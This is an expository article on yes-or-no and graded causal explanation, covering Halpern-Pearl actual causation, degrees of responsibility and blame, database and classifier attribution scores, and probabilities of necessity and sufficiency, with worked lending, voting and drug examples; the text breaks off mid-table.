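# Graded and yes-or-no causal explanations, and the scores proposed for an input's responsibility

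## Yes-or-no causal verdicts and the cases that strain them

A causal explanation of an event identifies the inputs that brought it about, such as people's acts, background conditions or the details on an application form. A binary explanation classifies each input as a cause or not a cause, while a graded explanation gives each input a number or rank for how responsible it was. Binary explanations have the longer history, and many of the scores that philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists have proposed since the early 2000s extend a binary definition or try to repair one. Much of the demand for scores comes from practice. Courts divide damages among several wrongdoers, doctors look for the main source of a symptom, and a person turned down by a bank may want to know which part of the application counted most against them.

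### Causes of one event

Type-level causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer" and "printing money causes inflation", describe what tends to produce events of a kind. Token claims concern a single case, such as the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. These examples come from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which is about token causation. A true type-level claim does not settle the token question. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg point out in *Degrees of Token Causality* that the same meal can have opposite effects on two people's blood glucose, so the average effect across a population may differ from the effect of one woman's lunch on a particular day.

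The traditional counterfactual test counts an input as a token cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea from a version David Hume wrote down in 1748 to the full theory the philosopher David Lewis built around it in 1973. Lewis thought of a cause as something that makes a difference from what would have happened without it.

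Applying the test requires a systematic way to work out what would have happened. Structural causal models provide one, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) gives a compact statement of them. The modeller describes the situation with variables. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and these values together form the "context". Every other variable is called endogenous and has an equation that computes its value from the other variables. If there are no feedback loops, one can solve the equations in order for a given context, and each variable gets exactly one value.

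An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. If the model contains the equation X = U + Y, intervening to set X to 7 means replacing that equation with X = 7 and recomputing whatever depends on X. U and Y keep their values, because the equation makes X depend on them and not the reverse. Interventions let us compute the but-for test. We set the candidate cause to a different value, keep the context fixed, and recompute to see whether the outcome changes.

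### The bank that checks only men

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, run the calculation on an invented lender, the Old Boys' Club Bank. The bank checks an applicant's credit only if the applicant is a man, and it rejects everyone else outright. Three equations describe the policy:

- check = (gender is male)
- check failed = check and (credit is bad)
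- loan = (not check failed) and (gender is male)

Bob and Alice both have bad credit, and the bank refuses both. The table follows the equations through each change one might imagine.

| Applicant | Change | Held fixed by hand | Check failed | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | none | nothing | yes | refused |
| Bob | credit to good | nothing | no | **granted** |
| Bob | gender to female | nothing | no | refused |
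| Alice | none | nothing | no | refused |
| Alice | credit to good | nothing | no | refused |
| Alice | gender to male | nothing | yes | refused |
| Alice | both traits | nothing | no | **granted** |
| Alice | gender to male | "check failed" at "no" | no | **granted** |

The but-for test works well in Bob's case. His credit was a cause of the refusal because he would have got the loan if his credit had been good. His gender was not a cause, since he would also have been refused as a woman.

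Neither of Alice's traits passes the test, although the bank's reason for refusing her is very clear. Better credit would not have helped, because the bank never checks a woman's credit. Being a man would not have helped either, because the bank would then have checked her credit and refused her for it.

One repair is to let sets of inputs count as causes. Changing gender and credit together reverses the decision, but changing either alone does not, so the pair is a smallest set on which the refusal depends. But this treats both traits alike, so one can say either that the pair is responsible and neither member is, or that each member is equally responsible. Urbaniak and colleagues rightly find both readings unsatisfying, because the bank never opened Alice's credit file, and an explanation that gives the file as much responsibility as the ban on women omits the most important fact of the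 case.

### Holding a fact fixed

The last row of the table provides the solution. Alice did not in fact fail a credit check, because she never had one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, the bank grants the loan. Changing her credit has no such effect, because the last equation yields a refusal as long as her gender is female, whatever else we hold fixed.

A fact held in this way is a witness. The definition of an actual cause that uses witnesses goes back to Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl in 2001; they revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015 into what the literature calls the modified definition. Take a model M in a context u. A set of inputs C with actual values c\* is an actual cause of the outcome Y = y\* if there is a set T of other variables, the witnesses, that meets three conditions:

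- *Factivity.* C = c\* and Y = y\* both hold in the actual situation, and the witnesses have their actual values t\*.
- *Witnessed necessity.* For some alternative values c′, setting C to c′ while holding T at t\* makes Y differ from y\*.
- *Minimality.* No smaller part of C meets the conditions above.

If the set of witnesses is empty, witnessed necessity is the but-for test, so any single input that passes that test, such as Bob's credit, is also an actual cause. Minimality excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. Minimality also removes Alice's credit from the explanation, because her gender qualifies alone and so the pair of gender and credit does not.

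Freezing "check failed" looks suspicious because the last row of the table describes a man with bad credit who is checked and does not fail, which the bank's own rules exclude. Halpern and Pass grant that freezing variables looks ad hoc at first, but they defend it with another lending example. Suppose gender affects a lending decision through salary and also through prejudice about who is reliable. To isolate the effect through salary, one freezes perceived reliability and varies gender. Alice's gender likewise affects her loan in two ways, through the outright ban and through the credit check, and freezing "check failed" leaves only the effect of the ban. Urbaniak and colleagues offer further support that does not rely on counterfactuals. They trace how the equations actually produced the refusal and find that credit enters only through "check failed", which was false, so credit had no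 influence on the refusal.

Still, holding facts fixed can mislead. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote into a man's coffee, and an assassin who adds poison only because the antidote is there. The man survives. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote is removed, he dies, so the antidote counts as an actual cause of his survival, even though there would have been no danger without the bodyguard's act. Halpern's remedy is to discount imagined situations that are much less normal than the real one, in this case the situation where the assassin adds the poison with no antidote in the cup. This works for the example but requires a judgement about normality that the equations do not contain.

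Yes-or-no verdicts can also be slow to compute. A model with n variables has up to 2ⁿ sets of witnesses to try. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single input is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large model.

### Preemption and overdetermination

Alice's case is an example of what philosophers call preemption, in which one input produces the outcome and thereby stops another that would otherwise have produced it. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the place where it stood. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test, yet almost everyone regards her throw as the cause.

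A model that handles the case needs variables for the two hits as well as the two throws. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's hits the intact bottle if he throws and Suzy's has not hit it. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. The same argument fails for Billy because it would require holding fixed that Suzy's rock missed, when in fact it hit. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) still uses the example this way, treating Suzy's throw as a cause "contingent on" the context of Billy's miss.

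In overdetermination, several inputs were each enough for the outcome and all of them operated. For example, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest as lightning strikes a tree, and either would have burned the forest down, so removing just one does not prevent the fire. Witnesses do not help, because nothing cut either process short. Under the modified definition, the match and the lightning are a cause together, and each is only "part of a cause". The original definition was more permissive and allowed other inputs to be set, within limits, to values they did not have. Without the match, the fire depends on the lightning, and vice versa, so under that definition each is a cause in its own right.

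It is hard to say which verdict is better. Lewis thought such cases unsuitable for testing a theory of causation because people have no clear judgements about them. Halpern sees merit in both verdicts, since people call the lightning a cause, but the modified definition distinguishes this fire from one that needed both the match and the lightning, where each is a cause outright.

The verdict also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves the hits out of the bottle story and writes only that the bottle shatters if either child throws, Suzy and Billy become interchangeable, and the model has the same form as the forest-fire model. Adding variables can change the verdict too. If the fire model has separate variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", then holding "match only" at its actual value of false and removing the lightning leaves no fire, so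 the lightning counts as a cause rather than part of one. Halpern defends this as a feature, arguing that a modeller who includes the mechanism must care about it. A yes-or-no verdict is therefore relative to a model, and so is any score computed from the same equations.

No definition of actual cause is settled. Halpern knew of no convincing way to show that one definition is the right one, and offered the modified version as useful. Other definitions are still under revision. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) argues that two definitions put forward by Andreas and Günther are equivalent. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that some authors have stopped looking for a single definition and accept several notions of actual cause. Even so, the modified definition is a sensible place to start, since it handles Alice and Suzy correctly and several of the graded scores build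 on it or on its predecessors.

### The same list for different cases

Even if every input on a definition's list of causes belongs there, the list doesn't show how responsible each one is. This complaint started the work on scores. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) illustrates it with two elections among eleven voters, one won 11–0 and the other 6–5. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, which was current at the time, everyone who voted for the winner is a cause of the victory in both elections. In the close race, any one of the six could have reversed the result. In the landslide, each vote counts as a cause because it would be decisive if five of the other voters had gone the other way. Yet a voter in the landslide seems much less responsible for the result than one of the six in the close race.

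The permissiveness of the original definition has stranger effects. Halpern reports an observation by the philosopher Jonathan Livengood that if a candidate wins a vote 17–2, only the seventeen who voted for the winner are causes of the win. But if there is also a third candidate, who receives no votes, the two people who voted for the loser become causes too. The definition lets us suppose that eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate instead, and then a switch to the third candidate by either of the loser's voters would produce a tie.

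The modified definition solves only part of the problem. In the 6–5 election, each of the six majority voters is a cause alone. In the 11–0 election, no single voter is a cause, but any six together are, so each of the eleven is part of a cause. However, each majority voter in a 7–4 election is also part of a cause, because any two of the seven could have reversed the result together. The label "part of a cause" therefore doesn't distinguish a voter who needed one other voter to change the result from one who needed five. The size of the joint cause does, and Chockler and Halpern's answer was to turn a count of this sort into a score.

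In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are causes. If it takes 80, only A is a cause, because A's discharge was enough to kill them and B's was not. If it takes 50, neither company alone is a cause, but the two together are. B dumps the same amount in all three versions, yet the verdict on B changes from cause to no cause to part of a cause as the lethal amount falls. Halpern does not claim to know the right answer for 80 kilograms. Lawyers would typically want to call B a contributing cause there, and he suggests that degrees of responsibility and blame may handle the case better than another change to the definition of cause.

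The elections and the river have few inputs, but Illari and colleagues make the same point with outcomes that have many. A person's low blood glucose at ten on a Tuesday morning may be due to type 1 diabetes, exercise the day before, that morning's insulin dose and breakfast, among other things. The British government's 2007 Foresight obesity map has 108 nodes and about 300 causal links, so one could truthfully list more than a hundred factors behind the obesity rate of one town in one year. Illari and colleagues call this "causal overload", by analogy with information overload. Such a long list would be correct but nearly useless to anyone who has to decide what to change.

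A defender of binary causation can reply, as Lewis did, that every event has many causes of equal standing and that people mention only the ones worth mentioning in the conversation. If the flowers die while their owner is on holiday, they would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, so both omissions pass the but-for test. Nobody mentions the Queen, because nobody expected her to come, but on Lewis's view her omission is still a cause. This explains well why people leave the Queen out. It helps less with the glucose reading, where the exercise, the insulin and the breakfast are all relevant to the person asking, who wants to know which of them mattered most.

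### What a number could mean

"How much did it contribute?" can be answered with quite different numbers. Sometimes the question means how much of an outcome an input caused. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, discuss three people who each release ten litres of toxic liquid near a lake. All of X's liquid ends up in the water, all of Y's evaporates, and a single drop of Z's gets in, so X caused more pollution than Z. Likewise, if one director's decisions lost a company a million dollars and another's lost it a hundred thousand, the first caused ten times as much of the loss. These numbers measure the outcome and don't require degrees of causation, because we could calculate them by answering yes or no to whether the person caused each litre of pollution or dollar of loss.

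Other outcomes can't be divided into portions. If two people cause a man's death, it makes no sense to say that one of them caused more of the death, though people do sometimes say that one was more of a cause of it. Alice's refusal and the election victories are also indivisible, so their scores have to express how far an input caused the whole outcome. Baron and colleagues deny that causation itself has such degrees, and would replace them with some other graded fact about the case, such as how hard each attacker struck. In the river case, a company's share of the pollutant is easily confused with its degree of responsibility for the fish's death. Company A supplied 100 of the 160 kilograms, or five-eighths, whatever the tolerance of the fish, but that doesn't make it five-eighths responsible for their death. If the fatal amount was 80 kilograms, A's discharge would have killed them all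 without B's.

A number may also measure how sure someone is that an input was a cause. Suppose an auditor at the Old Boys' Club Bank knows that a refused applicant had bad credit but doesn't know the applicant's gender. If men and women with bad credit apply equally often, the auditor should put the chance that credit was the cause at one half. This number reflects the auditor's uncertainty, since credit was the cause if the applicant was a man and played no part if the applicant was a woman.

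The same ambiguity affects experiments in which people rate causes on a scale. O'Neill and colleagues, in *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022), discuss a forest fire that follows a lightning strike in a dry climate, and ask whether people treat the lightning as the stronger cause or the only one. A rating in the middle of the scale might mean "a weak cause" or "I am not certain it was a cause". Baron and colleagues lean towards the second reading, since middle ratings tended to come with low confidence. Illari and colleagues point to a later experiment in the same study, about businesses dumping waste, in which some participants were completely confident that a business had been a weak cause.

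## Counting how many changes would make an input decisive

An input is decisive for the outcome if it passes the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern measure how far an input is from being decisive by counting the fewest other variables that would have to change from their actual values before the outcome depended on the input. If that number is k, the input's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). A decisive input has k = 0 and scores 1, an input that is not a cause scores 0, and every other cause scores in between.

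Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, on which the score builds, a set of changes is allowed only if the outcome still occurs after those changes but disappears when the input changes too.

### The election, computed

Suppose that m of eleven voters chose the winner. A winning vote is decisive only when the count is 6–5, so m − 6 of the other winning voters would have to switch first. Each winning vote scores 1/(m − 5), and each losing vote scores 0.

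| Result | Other votes that must switch (k) | Score of each winning vote | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 9–2 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6, about 1.83 |

The scores are not shares of the victory, which would sum to 1. As the last column shows, they sum to 6 in the close race and to 11/6 in the landslide. Each voter in the landslide scores 1/6, whereas a method that divides one victory among eleven identical voters, such as the Shapley value, has to give each of them 1/11.

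The score measures redundancy. Lightning and a match each score 1 if a forest fire needed both, and 1/2 if either was enough. The original definition calls both of them causes in either case, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points to responsibility as the way to distinguish the two cases. Engineers can also use the score to measure fault tolerance. If three states of a system are each enough to satisfy a requirement, each scores 1/3, and the system can lose any two of them and still meet the requirement.

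### Frozen facts and joint causes

Only variables that take a new value add to k, so holding a variable at its actual value leaves k unchanged. In the bottle example, Suzy's throw becomes decisive once we hold fixed that Billy missed, so she scores 1 and Billy scores 0. In the cruder model without variables for the hits, each scores 1/2. At the Old Boys' Club Bank, holding fixed that Alice failed no credit check gives her gender a score of 1, while her credit gets 0.

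These results depend on small decisions about how to count. Freezing Billy's miss means imagining that a perfect thrower throws at an intact bottle and misses. Chockler and Halpern let the modeller rule out such settings as unreasonable, in which case we have to suppose that Billy does not throw, and Suzy's score drops to 1/2. The later *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) restates the definition with k as the size of the smallest witness, so frozen variables count as well as changed ones. That also gives Suzy 1/2 and halves the score of Alice's gender.

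Halpern's modified definition allows only freezing, so it rules out the changes that k counted. The natural replacement for the score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest joint cause containing the input. In the 11–0 election, any six votes form a joint cause, so each vote again scores 1/6. The five voters who previously had to switch are now part of the cause. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Halpern suggests reading "part of a cause" under the modified definition as "cause", so each of the eleven votes still counts as a cause.

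The original and modified definitions give different scores in Livengood's 17–2 vote with an unsupported third candidate. Under the original definition, a supporter of the winner becomes decisive after seven other supporters switch to the loser, so they score 1/8. A voter who opposed the winner becomes decisive only after eight supporters switch to the third candidate, so they score 1/9. It is hard to accept that voting against a candidate makes someone almost as responsible for the victory as voting for that candidate. Under the modified definition, the opponent scores 0. Any eight of the seventeen supporters could have reversed the result on their own, so minimality excludes the opponent from every joint cause.

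### Blame as expected responsibility

Degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends instead on what the agent believed before acting. We list the situations that the agent considered possible, give each a probability, and work out how responsible the act would be in each one. The degree of blame is the average, weighted by probability:

degree of blame = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

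The main example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and nine have blanks, and nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1, and the others have responsibility 0. But each marksman considered ten situations equally likely and would be fully responsible in only one, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

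A marksman who was wrongly certain that his gun held blanks would get a blame of 0 even if his shot killed the prisoner. Using the beliefs the agent should have had can avoid this. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, the doctor's own beliefs give a blame of 0. If the danger is well documented in the medical literature, a lawyer can argue for using the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure, which give a high blame. The formula works with either set of beliefs and doesn't determine which to use.

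The degree of blame also depends on whether we use beliefs from before or after the event. Suppose Joe sprays his cornfield with an insecticide that raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs Glenn $300. Before Glenn falls ill, the expected harm from spraying is $30. Once he has a cold, there is a two-thirds chance that he would have caught it anyway and a one-third chance that the spraying was decisive. Joe's degree of blame is then 1/3, which Chockler and Halpern translate into $100 of damage.

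Because blame is an average of responsibility over the situations an agent considers possible, a blame score doesn't distinguish redundant causes from the agent's uncertainty. Suppose Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely: the bottle is already broken, her rock and Billy's will hit together, hers will hit first, or Billy will not throw. Her responsibility in these is 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her blame is 5/8. A blame of 1/2 could mean that she knew two rocks would hit together, or that she thought full responsibility and none were equally likely.

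### Weight and likelihood

Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their score. The only voter in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each of the 100 majority voters in a 100–99 election, although those 100 may feel that their responsibility is more diffuse. Other critics make the opposite objection, that extra causes should not dilute anyone's responsibility. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* says the score qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

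The count does not depend on how strongly an input acts. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold 999, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. Intuitively, the first person is more responsible. Chockler and Halpern say each person scores 1/2. By their definition each should score 1, because removing either one of the loads would have prevented the collapse, but both calculations give the two people equal scores.

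They propose to fix this with weights. An input of weight w would score w/(v + w), where v is the smallest total weight of other variables that must change to make the input decisive. In their own porch example, both people still score 1, because each is decisive without any other change and v is therefore 0. The scores do differ if the porch can bear only 50 pounds, so that either load is enough for the collapse. The heavier load then scores 900/1,000 and the lighter one 100/1,000.

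Weights also have to correct for the choice of variables. If one variable represents the first voter in the 11–0 election and a second represents the other ten, only one change is needed, and the first voter's score rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Giving the second variable a weight of ten, one for each voter it represents, produces 1/11. A weight of five restores 1/6, but choosing it requires already knowing how many of the ten would have had to switch.

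The count also doesn't depend on how likely the changes are. Changing the votes of five wavering voters adds five to k, and so does changing the votes of five members of the candidate's family, though only the wavering voters might really have voted the other way. Ruling out unreasonable settings is a crude remedy, because it either counts a change in full or excludes it.

### Records in a database

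Computer scientists have used the score to explain answers from databases. The causes are records, and the outcome is the answer to a query, or question put to the database. If adding records can never change a query's answer from true to false, only deletions matter. A record's responsibility is then 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other records one must delete so that the answer stays true but becomes false if the record itself is also deleted.

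*Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2023) gives an example that we adapt here to bank accounts. One table lists the approved accounts a, b and c. Another lists transfers from a to b, from c to d, and from b to itself. The query asks whether any transfer ran between approved accounts, and the answer is yes. Deleting the approval of b changes the answer to no, so the approval of b scores 1. The transfer from a to b becomes decisive only after we delete the transfer from b to itself, so it scores 1/2. The transfer from b to itself and the approval of a also score 1/2. The approval of c and the transfer from c to d score 0.

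Salimi, Bertossi and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying Causal Effects on Query Answering in Databases*, objected that this ranking can be unintuitive. In their example, six records each describe a link in a network, and the query asks whether there is a path from a to b. The three paths are a direct link, a route of two links through c, and a route of three links through d and e. To make any link decisive, we must delete one link from each of the two paths it does not belong to, so all six links score 1/3. Salimi and colleagues think that the direct link contributes most, because it connects a to b by itself.

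One proposed measure, called causal effect, assumes that a coin flip decides whether each of the other records is present. A record's causal effect is the probability that the answer is yes when the record is present, minus the probability that it is yes when the record is absent. A path is certain when the direct link is present. When it is absent, the two-link route is complete with probability 1/4 and the three-link route with probability 1/8, so the probability of a path is 1 − (3/4 × 7/8) = 11/32. The direct link's causal effect is therefore 1 − 11/32 = 21/32.

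| Route from a to b | Responsibility of each link | Causal effect of each link |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1/3 | 21/32, about 0.66 |
| Through c | 1/3 | 7/32, about 0.22 |
| Through d and e | 1/3 | 3/32, about 0.09 |

Bertossi (2020), in *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, admits that the definition of causal effect may look arbitrary. However, *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) identifies it with the Banzhaf power index, an older measure from game theory that gives the fraction of all possible sets of other players in which a given player is decisive. Causal effect therefore measures how often a record would be decisive, whereas responsibility depends on the fewest changes needed to make it decisive. Like responsibilities, causal effects need not sum to 1, and in the path example they sum to 1.375.

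Causal effect does worse on the cases that motivated responsibility. The lightning has an effect of 1/2 in both forest fires, whether or not the match was also needed. For the elections, we can treat each vote for the winner as a record and ask whether there are at least six. In the 6–5 race, a vote matters only if all five of the others are present, so its effect is 1/32, or about 0.03. In the landslide, a vote matters if exactly five of the other ten are present, so its effect is 252/1,024, or about 0.25. The landslide voter therefore scores nearly eight times as high as the voter in the close race. Because coin flips determine which votes are present, the score doesn't reflect the fact that every vote in the close race was needed. Causal effect is therefore better suited to ranking the records behind one answer than to comparing one case with another.

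Even for one answer, the best score depends on the query. Azúa and Bertossi (2025), in *Alignment of Explanation Scores in Data Management*, note that responsibility sometimes gives the more intuitive result. They studied a common class of yes-or-no queries that use each table at most once, and identified exactly the queries for which the two scores never rank a pair of records in opposite orders. For every other query in the class, they can construct a database where the orders conflict, provided that some records may be exempt from deletion.

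Responsibility is especially crude when the answer is a number. In *The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management*, Azúa and Bertossi (2025) point out that responsibility registers any change in a total, "no matter how small", while causal effect accounts for the size of the change. They also replace the coin flips with arbitrary probabilities, which can reflect how reliable each record's source is. The score then accounts for likelihood, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

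### Feature values in a loan application

A classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "refuse" or "approve", to a list of feature values. In Bertossi's example, a classifier refuses a loan to an 18-year-old plumber who lives in Harlem and earns $70,000. Changing the age to 25 would reverse the decision, so age scores 1. Raising the income to $80,000 would reverse it only if the address also changed to Brooklyn, so income scores 1/2.

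The simple score works when each feature has two possible values, because there is only one way to change it, but age has many possible values. If 25 were the only age at which the plumber would get the loan, his age would still score 1. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an American bank that has refused a customer a loan. Among millions of past customers, one was identical to her except for being born in Luxembourg, and got the loan. Her place of birth was decisive in the counterfactual sense, but it would be a poor explanation to give her.

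Their RESP score therefore averages over the values a feature could take. Write 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. For a refused applicant, we choose a set of other features to change, check that the applicant would still be refused, and then calculate:

RESP = (1 − average label when the feature takes a random value) / (1 + number of other features changed)

The numerator is the probability that a new value of the feature would turn the refusal into an approval. We first try changing no other features, then sets of one other feature, then sets of two, and so on until this probability is above zero. If several sets of that size work, we take the highest score.

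Suppose age has fifty equally likely values and only one leads to approval. Age then scores 1/50, or 0.02, instead of 1. If half of all incomes would lead to approval once the address has changed, income scores 0.5/2 = 0.25 and now ranks above age.

Because the search stops at the smallest workable set, an input's score can, strangely, rise when the input becomes less able to reverse the decision by itself. Suppose that 90% of ages would lead to approval if the plumber also had a different job. Age still scores 0.02, because the search ends once it finds the one age that works alone. If the bank began refusing 25-year-olds too, the search would go on to include the job, and the score for age would rise to 0.9/2 = 0.45, more than twenty times its earlier value.

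RESP also requires a probability distribution over possible applicants. Bertossi and colleagues conclude that the score is meaningless if it uses only the applicants in a data sample. They instead used each feature's observed frequencies and treated the features as independent, which ignores correlations such as the one between age and income. On real credit data, RESP came very close to an explanation that other researchers had derived from the inner workings of a credit-risk model.

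## Scoring necessity and sufficiency with probabilities

In 1999, Judea Pearl proposed scores that are probabilities, unlike Chockler and Halpern's approach of counting changes. His scores separately measure whether the outcome needed the input, which is all the but-for test covers, and whether the input was enough to bring the outcome about.

### Three probabilities

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2013, first released in 2000) defines the scores for an input X and an outcome Y that each either occur or do not. Y₁ is whether Y would occur if we intervened to make X occur, and Y₀ is whether Y would occur if we intervened to prevent X.

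- *Probability of necessity:* PN = P(Y₀ = no | X = yes, Y = yes). Given that the input and the outcome both occurred, this is the chance that the outcome would have been absent without the input.
- *Probability of sufficiency:* PS = P(Y₁ = yes | X = no, Y = no). Given that neither occurred, this is the chance that the input would have produced the outcome.
- *Probability of necessity and sufficiency:* PNS = P(Y₁ = yes and Y₀ = no). This is the chance that the outcome would occur with the input and would not occur without it.

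The scores can be understood as shares of groups of people. Suppose a drug sometimes causes a rash. Some people would get the rash only if they took the drug, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) calls them "responders". Others would get it either way, others would never get it, and a few might get it only if they did not take the drug. PNS is the share of responders in the whole population. PN is the share of responders among people who took the drug and have a rash; the rest of that group would have had the rash anyway. PS is the share of responders among people who did not take the drug and have no rash; the rest of that group would never get it.

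PN therefore suits a lawsuit over harm that has already happened, while PS suits a health official who wants to know what an exposure would do to people who are still healthy and unexposed. PNS combines the two:

PNS = P(X and Y both occur) × PN + P(neither occurs) × PS

### What data can establish

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug at the same moment, so we cannot tell from data who is a responder. In an invented trial that Tian and Pearl use, 16 of every 1,000 patients die if they receive a drug and 14 of every 1,000 die if they do not. These results would fit a drug that kills 2 patients in every 1,000 and saves nobody, which makes PNS 0.002. They would also fit a drug that kills all 16 who die with it and saves all 14 who would die without it, which makes PNS 0.016. The trial alone places PNS between these values and does not limit PN or PS. Ordinary records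 of who took the drug and who died give only an upper limit on PNS.

Two assumptions produce exact values. Exogeneity means that there is no confounding: people who have the input would respond to it, or to its absence, in the same way as people who do not have it. Monotonicity means that the input never prevents the outcome in anyone. Under both assumptions,

- PNS = P(Y | X) − P(Y | not X)
- PN = (RR − 1)/RR
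- PS = [P(Y | X) − P(Y | not X)] / [1 − P(Y | not X)]

Here RR is the relative risk, P(Y | X) divided by P(Y | not X). The formula for PN gives the excess share, which is the fraction of cases among exposed people in excess of the number expected without the exposure.

In the insecticide example, spraying raised the chance of a cold from 20% to 30%, so the relative risk is 1.5. PN is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, the same as Joe's degree of blame. PS is 0.1/0.8 = 1/8, and PNS is 1/10. If the spray might also prevent some colds, PN could be anywhere between 1/3 and 1 under exogeneity alone. The excess share is then the minimum value of PN, so a relative risk above 2 still implies a PN above one half. Some courts use a rule of thumb based on this fact.

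Confounding is more damaging. Tian and Pearl imagine that the family of Mr A, who chose to take the drug and died, sues its manufacturer. The manufacturer points to the trial, where the excess share is only (0.016 − 0.014)/0.016 = 0.125. But there are also records of patients who chose for themselves, half of whom took the drug. Of every 1,000 who took it, 2 died, and of every 1,000 who avoided it, 28 died. Deaths among those who avoided it therefore amount to 14 per 1,000 of all patients. The trial's death rate without the drug is also 14 per 1,000, so everyone who would die without the drug must be among the patients who avoid it. Since Mr A took the drug, he would have lived without it, and PN is 1.

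Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and the inference requires the trial and the records to describe the same population. Still, the example shows that a routine calculation can be far off. It gives a one-in-eight chance that the drug was to blame, while the trial and the records together imply that the drug was certainly to blame. In the same data, PS, the probability that taking the drug would have killed a patient who avoided it and survived, is only between 0.002 and 0.031.

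Such gaps are common with rare outcomes. Anything sufficient for a rare outcome must also be rare, so a second sufficient cause is probably not present in the same case. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) concludes that even a moderately strong cause of a rare event was probably necessary for it, although its PS may be small. When exact values can't be determined, an analyst can narrow the bounds using partial knowledge of which variables affect which, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does.

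### Opposite rankings

PN and PS can also rank two causes of the same event in opposite orders. Suppose that a forest fire requires dry brush and a spark. The brush is dry on 90% of days. A dropped match provides a spark on 10% of days and lightning on 20%, all independently. When the brush is dry, the chance of a fire is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28, and when it is wet the chance is 0. When someone drops a match, the chance of a fire is 0.9, and otherwise it is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The formulas above then give these scores:

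| Input | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry brush | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Match | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

The fire could not have happened without dry brush, but lightning might have started it without the match. On a day without a fire, however, adding a match would probably have started one, and drying the brush probably would not have. PNS is higher for the match because a match usually lands in dry brush, while dry brush is usually not exposed to a spark. Which cause counts as greater still depends on the purpose, and someone who wants to know what would have prevented this fire has good reason to prefer PN. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio has used conflicts between necessity and sufficiency to argue against degrees of causation altogether.

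Reporting both scores avoids having to choose between them. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, report both to diagnose errors by AI models that work with images and video as well as text. They break a task into steps and, for each step on which the final answer depends, insert a correct answer, a wrong answer or nothing. A step's N-Score is the fraction of the model's successes that turn into failures when that step alone gets worse. Its S-Score is the fraction of failures that turn into successes when that step alone gets better. These are the formulas for PN and PS given above, but Hu and colleagues treat them as lower bounds because a wrong answer sometimes helps a model more than no answer, which violates monotonicity.

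In one of their tasks, supplying the correct answer to a single step raised final accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, so the step's S-Score is 0.38/0.73, or about 0.52. Across twelve models, supplying the step with the highest S-Score produced 84% of the improvement from supplying every step. This was rarely the step the models performed worst on in isolation, so ranking steps by individual performance would usually have identified the wrong one to fix.

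### The bank with exceptions

Urbaniak and colleagues test these scores on a probabilistic version of the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men and refuses everyone it does not check. Its loan officers make exceptions by approving 5% of the men who fail the check and refusing 10% of the women who pass it. Half of the applicants are men, and half of each gender have good credit. The chance of getting a loan is as follows.

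| Applicant | Bad credit | Good credit |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
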